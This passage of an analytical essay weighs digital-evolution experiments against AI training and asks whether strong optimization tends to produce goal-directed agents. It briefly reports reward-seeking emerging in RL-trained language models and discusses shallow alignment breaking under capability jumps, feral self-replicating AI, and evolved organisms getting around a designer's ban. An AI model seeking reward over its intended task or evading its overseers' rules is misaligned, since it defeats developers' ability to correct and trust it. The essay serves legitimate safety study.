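The effect also does not appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The reason is unclear, because Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model that showed the effect, including how it was trained.

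### Which behaviours training spreads

Some researchers now describe reinforcement learning with the mathematics of natural selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation adapted from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become more common. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's answers, its log-odds L change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

Here κη is a constant for the training method, and g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. For a given g, a behaviour found in 1 per cent of answers gains log-odds at only about a twenty-fifth of the rate of one found in half of them. In the standard equation for natural selection, however, a variant with a fixed advantage gains log-odds at the same rate whether it is rare or common. A rare behaviour is slow to spread at first in this kind of training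 because training can reinforce only what the model tries.

A similar equation predicts how far the reward will rise. The reward rises quickly while the model's attempts at a problem differ widely in quality, then levels off near the best result the model could already have reached by trying repeatedly. With the equation's constant fitted to one run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This levelling-off resembles the plateaus in digital evolution, since selection stops making progress when no useful variation is left.

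These equations treat each behaviour separately, but a habit such as reward-seeking can be useful in many environments. Van der Weij and colleagues developed a framework for measuring training pressures and tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning (Apollo Research, December 2026). Like the simpler model in *Physics of RL*, it predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

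The o3 results are consistent with this prediction, and OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation as training continued across diverse environments. But Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training, not different degrees of variety in the environments. Testing the prediction would require several training runs with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.

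### What digital worlds lacked

A single Sokoban network has to handle a vast number of levels, and a single chess network has to handle positions that no game has reached before. By contrast, each agent in POET trained on about one course at a time, and an organism in Tierra only had to copy itself.

The trained networks could also plan without a large penalty. Leela's network does the same amount of calculation for every move, whether or not it looks ahead, and the Sokoban agent could walk in circles while it planned. In Tierra, by contrast, every extra instruction delays an organism's offspring.

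Planning also requires enough information to predict what an action will do. Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules, and the networks see the whole board, so the result of a move is predictable. Avida's organisms could sense only the cell they stood on.

The language models started with far more than any digital organism, because they had learned from human writing before reinforcement learning began. That writing is full of tests, examiners and people trying to please them, so the models probably already reasoned about graders occasionally, and training only had to make this more common. The Sokoban network is the better comparison with digital organisms, because it started from random weights and still learned to plan.

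These systems did not need open-ended evolution, though. The designers of the chess and Sokoban networks chose a single game for each, with fixed rules and a fixed standard of success, and gradient descent produced search without generating any new problems to solve.

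## How far the stall counts as evidence about AI

Anyone who hopes that AI training won't produce general, goal-directed agents might take comfort from the plateaus in digital evolution. The argument would go like this:

1. Digital worlds put their organisms under strong selection for many generations.
2. No general, goal-directed agents appeared.
3. If strong optimization tended to produce such agents, some would have appeared.
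4. Therefore strong optimization does not tend to produce them, in digital worlds or in AI training.

Step 2 is true as far as anyone knows, although researchers have hardly looked for planning inside evolved neural networks. Step 4 is already in doubt, because a neural network developed a working planner through ordinary training on Sokoban. A more cautious version could be that such agents arise only when designers supply a suitable task and network. How much the stall supports either version depends on how much selection there was, and on whether these worlds would have stalled anyway.

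### How much selection there was

Selection in the EQU experiment was in one sense very strong, because a new logic operation at least doubled an organism's energy supply, an advantage that few mutations in nature can match. But the search was small. With 3,600 organisms and almost 16,000 generations, each population produced roughly 58 million organisms. By comparison, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

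Comparing amounts of computation gives a similar picture. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six comparisons with biology to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the world. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra put that period at 10¹⁶ seconds, and assumed that at a typical moment 10²¹ animals were alive, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10,000 operations per second:

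10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

As a forecast, the work has dated. Its central prediction, the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast the computing available for AI would grow. The evolution anchor is still useful for judging the scale of digital experiments:

| Process | Computation | Times smaller than the anchor |
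|---|---|---|
| Tierra run that Standish analysed | 6 × 10⁹ instructions | about 10³¹ |
| One run of Enhanced POET | about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations | about 10²² |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ operations | |

The POET figure assumes that each of the 750 processor cores carried out ten billion operations a second for 12 days. The real computer needs many operations to execute one Tierran instruction, but even at a thousand operations per instruction, the Tierra run would be about 10²⁸ times smaller than the anchor.

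The anchor is uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how detailed each neuron had to be. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted it to computation and got an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations using the efficiency of the human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole body. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's estimate, but the difference hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 10²².

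A more serious criticism, from Nuño Sempere, is that the anchor omits the computation needed to simulate the environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. Natural evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the missing computation but made little progress.

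If the environment received as much computation as the nervous systems, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 20 billion operations per second. That leaves only 10,000 operations per second for everything that happens to each worm, and nobody knows whether that is enough. Simulating every molecule would take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such detail is necessary, because designers could build an artificial environment that rewards reasoning directly.

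Designers could also avoid much of nature's waste. A lot of natural selection's power has gone into contests between immune systems and parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that a digital world might therefore need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than nature used.

Most digital worlds have not made those savings, however. Tierra selects for copying, which requires no reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence is also less of an advantage where lives are short, and Tierra favours organisms that reproduce quickly. More computing would not necessarily fix this. Geb's complexity grew only with the logarithm of its size, and a longer run does not add tasks to a fixed list.

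### What a stall is worth as evidence

A stall is strong evidence against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made a stall unlikely. Suppose we start out undecided about whether strong selection tends to produce general agents. Small, simple worlds would probably stall either way. Here are some invented probabilities, with the resulting belief calculated by Bayes' rule:

| Size of the experiment | Chance of a stall if selection tends to produce general agents | Chance of a stall if it does not | Belief that it does not, after a stall |
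|---|---|---|---|
| Small digital run | 0.9 | 0.99 | 52% |
| Run on nature's scale | 0.2 | 0.9 | 82% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9), or about 0.52, so the stall changes our estimate by only two percentage points, compared with 32 in the second row.

Researchers have run many digital worlds, but the runs share many of the same limitations, so they are not independent evidence. If the first of ten small runs stalled because it was too small, the next nine would probably stall for the same reason and add little evidence. Ten independent small runs would raise the belief from 50 to 72 per cent, so these ten would raise it by less.

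A success would have been much more informative. With the same numbers, a small run that produced a general agent would raise from 50 to 91 per cent the probability that selection tends to produce such agents. This is one reason to give more weight to the planner in the Sokoban network than to another stalled world, although that network is competent only at Sokoban.

The result depends on the 0.9. Someone who thinks Avida or Polyworld was rich enough to give general agents an even chance of appearing would use 0.5 instead, and a stall would then raise the belief to 66 per cent. An even chance is hard to defend, given the gap in computation and the fixed tasks and narrow senses of most digital organisms.

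### The planet where evolution succeeded

Natural evolution produced general, goal-directed agents, so strong optimization can produce them. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have argued from this that human engineers should be able to do the same. But a single case may not show whether selection *tends* to produce such agents.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where observers evolved have anyone to make the observation.

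With digital worlds, by contrast, experimenters also see the failures. Standish made this point when discussing why Tierra showed no growth in complexity, arguing that the anthropic principle applies to life on Earth but not to artificial life. If intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, nearly all planets stall as well. Comparing Earth with a typical digital run would then be like trying to explain why one ticket holder won the lottery and another didn't by looking at how they chose their numbers.

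Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms:

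| | Chance of heads before learning your room | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, since many more observers like us would exist if it were true. Some people object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the mere fact that humans evolved does not show whether intelligence is easy or extremely hard to evolve, so we have to look at the details of the evolutionary record.

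Moderate intelligence has evolved independently in several lineages, an example of convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. Humans could not be here to study the question unless their own ancestors had become intelligent, but they could have existed without intelligent octopuses, crows or elephants. These cases therefore suggest that moderate intelligence is not very hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. The evidence is weaker for human-level intelligence, which no other lineage has reached. It also leaves open whether octopus brains work in a way that could be scaled up, and whether the first neurons were unlikely to evolve.

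### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when the Earth's age was comparable to the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet's lifetime allows, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

In Carter's model, the luck consists of a few hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before the end of their habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. If humans appeared when 80 per cent of the Earth's habitable period had passed, the shares are:

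| Hard steps, n | Successful planets that finish at least this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Twenty hard steps would thus make our arrival surprisingly early. The economist Robin Hanson explained another consequence with a lock-picker who has one hour to open several locks, some of which take far longer than an hour on average. If we hear only about the attempts that succeed, all the hard locks seem to have taken about the same time, however much they differ in difficulty. We can therefore learn little about how hard a step was from how long it took in the Earth's history.

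Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model may underestimate the number of hard steps if catastrophes such as asteroid impacts can undo them, because the planets that complete every step will then tend to be ones where the later steps happened quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended the model to include such setbacks in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*.

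*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. Complex cells and animals may have had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen, and then evolved fairly readily. Humans would have appeared late because the Earth became suitable for them late. The paper presents this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

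In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that each transition might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but asks why the transitions are so evenly spaced, at intervals similar to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, whereas environmental delays would produce it only by coincidence. The five most popular candidate transitions are fairly evenly spaced, averaging 0.84 billion years apart, but five events are a small sample.

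For digital evolution, it matters which steps were hard. If the hard ones were the origin of life and of complex cells, designers can skip them, as Ray did by writing Tierra's ancestor by hand. If the first nervous system was a hard step, a world that starts with simple programs may never get past it, while one that starts with neural networks is already past it.

### Human evolution as a warning

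Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI safety writer, base a warning about AI on the mismatch between what natural selection favoured in humans and what humans want. The mismatch mattered little until people could reason well enough to invent contraception. Soares expects something similar in AI, where a system's good behaviour may turn out to have been shallow when its abilities increase suddenly.

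The stall is at most evidence about how often selection produces capable agents. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what such an agent will want, so the stall is not evidence against their warning.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies more directly that humans are very successful by population, with more than 10,000 times the numbers of a typical great ape species. Contraception has not wiped us out. If intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by other species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, but we have found none.

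Commenters on the post objected that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not they make the population larger. One of them imagined a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fraction p of the population carries the gene, and carriers leave 1.15 − 0.2p descendants each while the rest leave 1.1 − 0.2p. Carriers always leave more descendants than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. Once everyone has it, each organism leaves only 0.95 descendants, and the population shrinks.

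By this standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing. The post's author replied that any sensible measure would count humans as a success, and another commenter argued that groups with higher birth rates will eventually replace the rest. The commenter may be right, but that replacement would take many generations, whereas developers may not have long to correct a powerful AI.

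The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we know of only one species on Earth that ever developed advanced technology. The post concedes that we could not be here to discuss this if our ancestors had failed that way. Our survival so far at least shows that such a mismatch is not always quickly fatal.

Pope rejects the analogy itself, arguing that human abilities took off because culture let each generation keep some of what the last one had learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI training already keeps what it learns, so in Pope's view it cannot get a comparable speedup by retaining more.

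Pope compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn little from this. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly in other ways, for example if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data.

This is a good argument against expecting the same kind of jump, but it does not show that a trained system will have the goals its developers intended. Developers could also build something like culture by letting agents leave notes for their successors, as the agents in TerraLingua do.

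If human evolution is a poor guide to AI training because the two processes work so differently, as Pope argues, then Tierra and Avida are poor guides for much the same reason. Anyone who dismisses the warning from human evolution on these grounds should not find the stall very reassuring about AI.

AI development can resemble natural evolution more or less closely. Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions and so favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that those conditions are only a minimum. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas between unrelated systems, and choose which systems to keep, much as breeders choose docile animals. Boudry and Friederich still agree that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous. Such systems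 would be under intrinsic selection, as Tierra's programs are, but would be far more capable.

### When nobody can foresee the results

Researchers who want to overcome the stall face a further safety problem, because an open-ended system is supposed to produce things its designers did not expect. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can come apart:

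- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, such as a useful and harmless general intelligence.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards, such as survival or novelty.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary training, designers usually try to state what they want in the reward, while in open-ended search the explicit incentive is often only a guess about what might eventually lead there. Natural selection, for instance, never rewarded intelligence as such. Ecoffet and colleagues also note that much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, exists because we moved beyond the imperative to reproduce. Open-ended search may therefore depend on systems being free to depart from their explicit incentives, a freedom that safety researchers usually try to limit.

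Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended AI is necessarily unpredictable. They start from a definition with two parts. Let L(t, s) be the expected error of an observer who has watched the system up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time s. The system is open-ended if:

- for any later time s, there is a still later time u with L(t, u) > L(t, s), so an observer who stops watching will eventually face something harder to predict;
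- for any t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u), so watching for longer helps.

Unpredictability follows almost directly from the first part. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety test can go out of date as the system changes, and that no such system can be safe, fast and highly novel at once.

The argument is better evidence that open-ended systems can surprise us than that they are dangerous. Nobody could have predicted POET's later environments in detail, but it was clear in advance that they would be obstacle courses. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest looking for regularities of this kind, including in biology, where the evidence on whether evolution would repeat itself is mixed. Convergent evolution suggests that some outcomes recur even when evolution reaches them by different routes.

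POET's fixed world made the kinds of things it produced predictable, but it was also expected to make the system stall eventually. A system like SPADE, which writes its own environments as program code, has much looser limits. Adding a safety rule may not restore the tighter limits, since even Avida's organisms, which are not known to plan, evolved ways around Ofria's ban on faster reproduction.
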